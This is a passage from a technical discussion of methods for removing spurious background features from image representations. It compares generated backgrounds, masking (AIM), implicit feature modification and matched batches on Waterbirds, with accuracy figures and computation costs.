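| Generated backgrounds | The object, the kinds of background and, for fine-tuning, the groups | No copy helps to match views | Probably much of the background | Four generated pictures per training picture |
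| Implicit feature modification | Nothing | Not targeted | Probably little | Almost none |
| Learning-speed sampling | Nothing | Not targeted | Probably little | Tracking each picture's similarity |
| Matched batches | The form of the distribution of *s* | No copy helps, if *s* captures the feature | Whatever *s* captures | An autoencoder and a search for matches |

The closest available comparison is between generated backgrounds and AIM, which masks regions of the picture instead of dimensions. Both were tested on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. AIM raised worst-group accuracy from 71.1% to 77.3%, and the generated backgrounds raised it from 70.8% to 92.5%. But AIM had only class labels, and minimising the worst group's loss with group labels reached 91.6% without generated backgrounds. Group labels could therefore account for nearly all of the difference.

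Changing the images has an advantage over masking when the representation holds several copies of a feature. If the two views never share a background, no copy of the bamboo feature lowers the loss, whereas a mask has to suppress every copy. The encoder's output *h* could still keep some information about bamboo, as SimCLR's *h* kept information about rotation that the projection head's output *z* had lost.

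Keeping the bamboo out of the encoder during training becomes a drawback if someone later wants to classify habitats, because they will need a new encoder. If they had masked a frozen encoder instead, they could go back to the original representation at any time.

The work required also depends on the size of the dataset and on when someone discovers the spurious feature. Generating four backgrounds for each picture means about 19,000 images for Waterbirds and about five million for ImageNet. Qiang and colleagues estimate that computation for the matching step grows with the square of the dataset's size, so ImageNet would need more than a trillion comparisons without a faster search. Implicit feature modification adds almost no computation to a training run, but it still requires one. Someone who downloads DINOv2 and then finds that it confuses mallards with landbirds usually can't repeat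 its pre-training, and has to correct the representation or the classifier instead.
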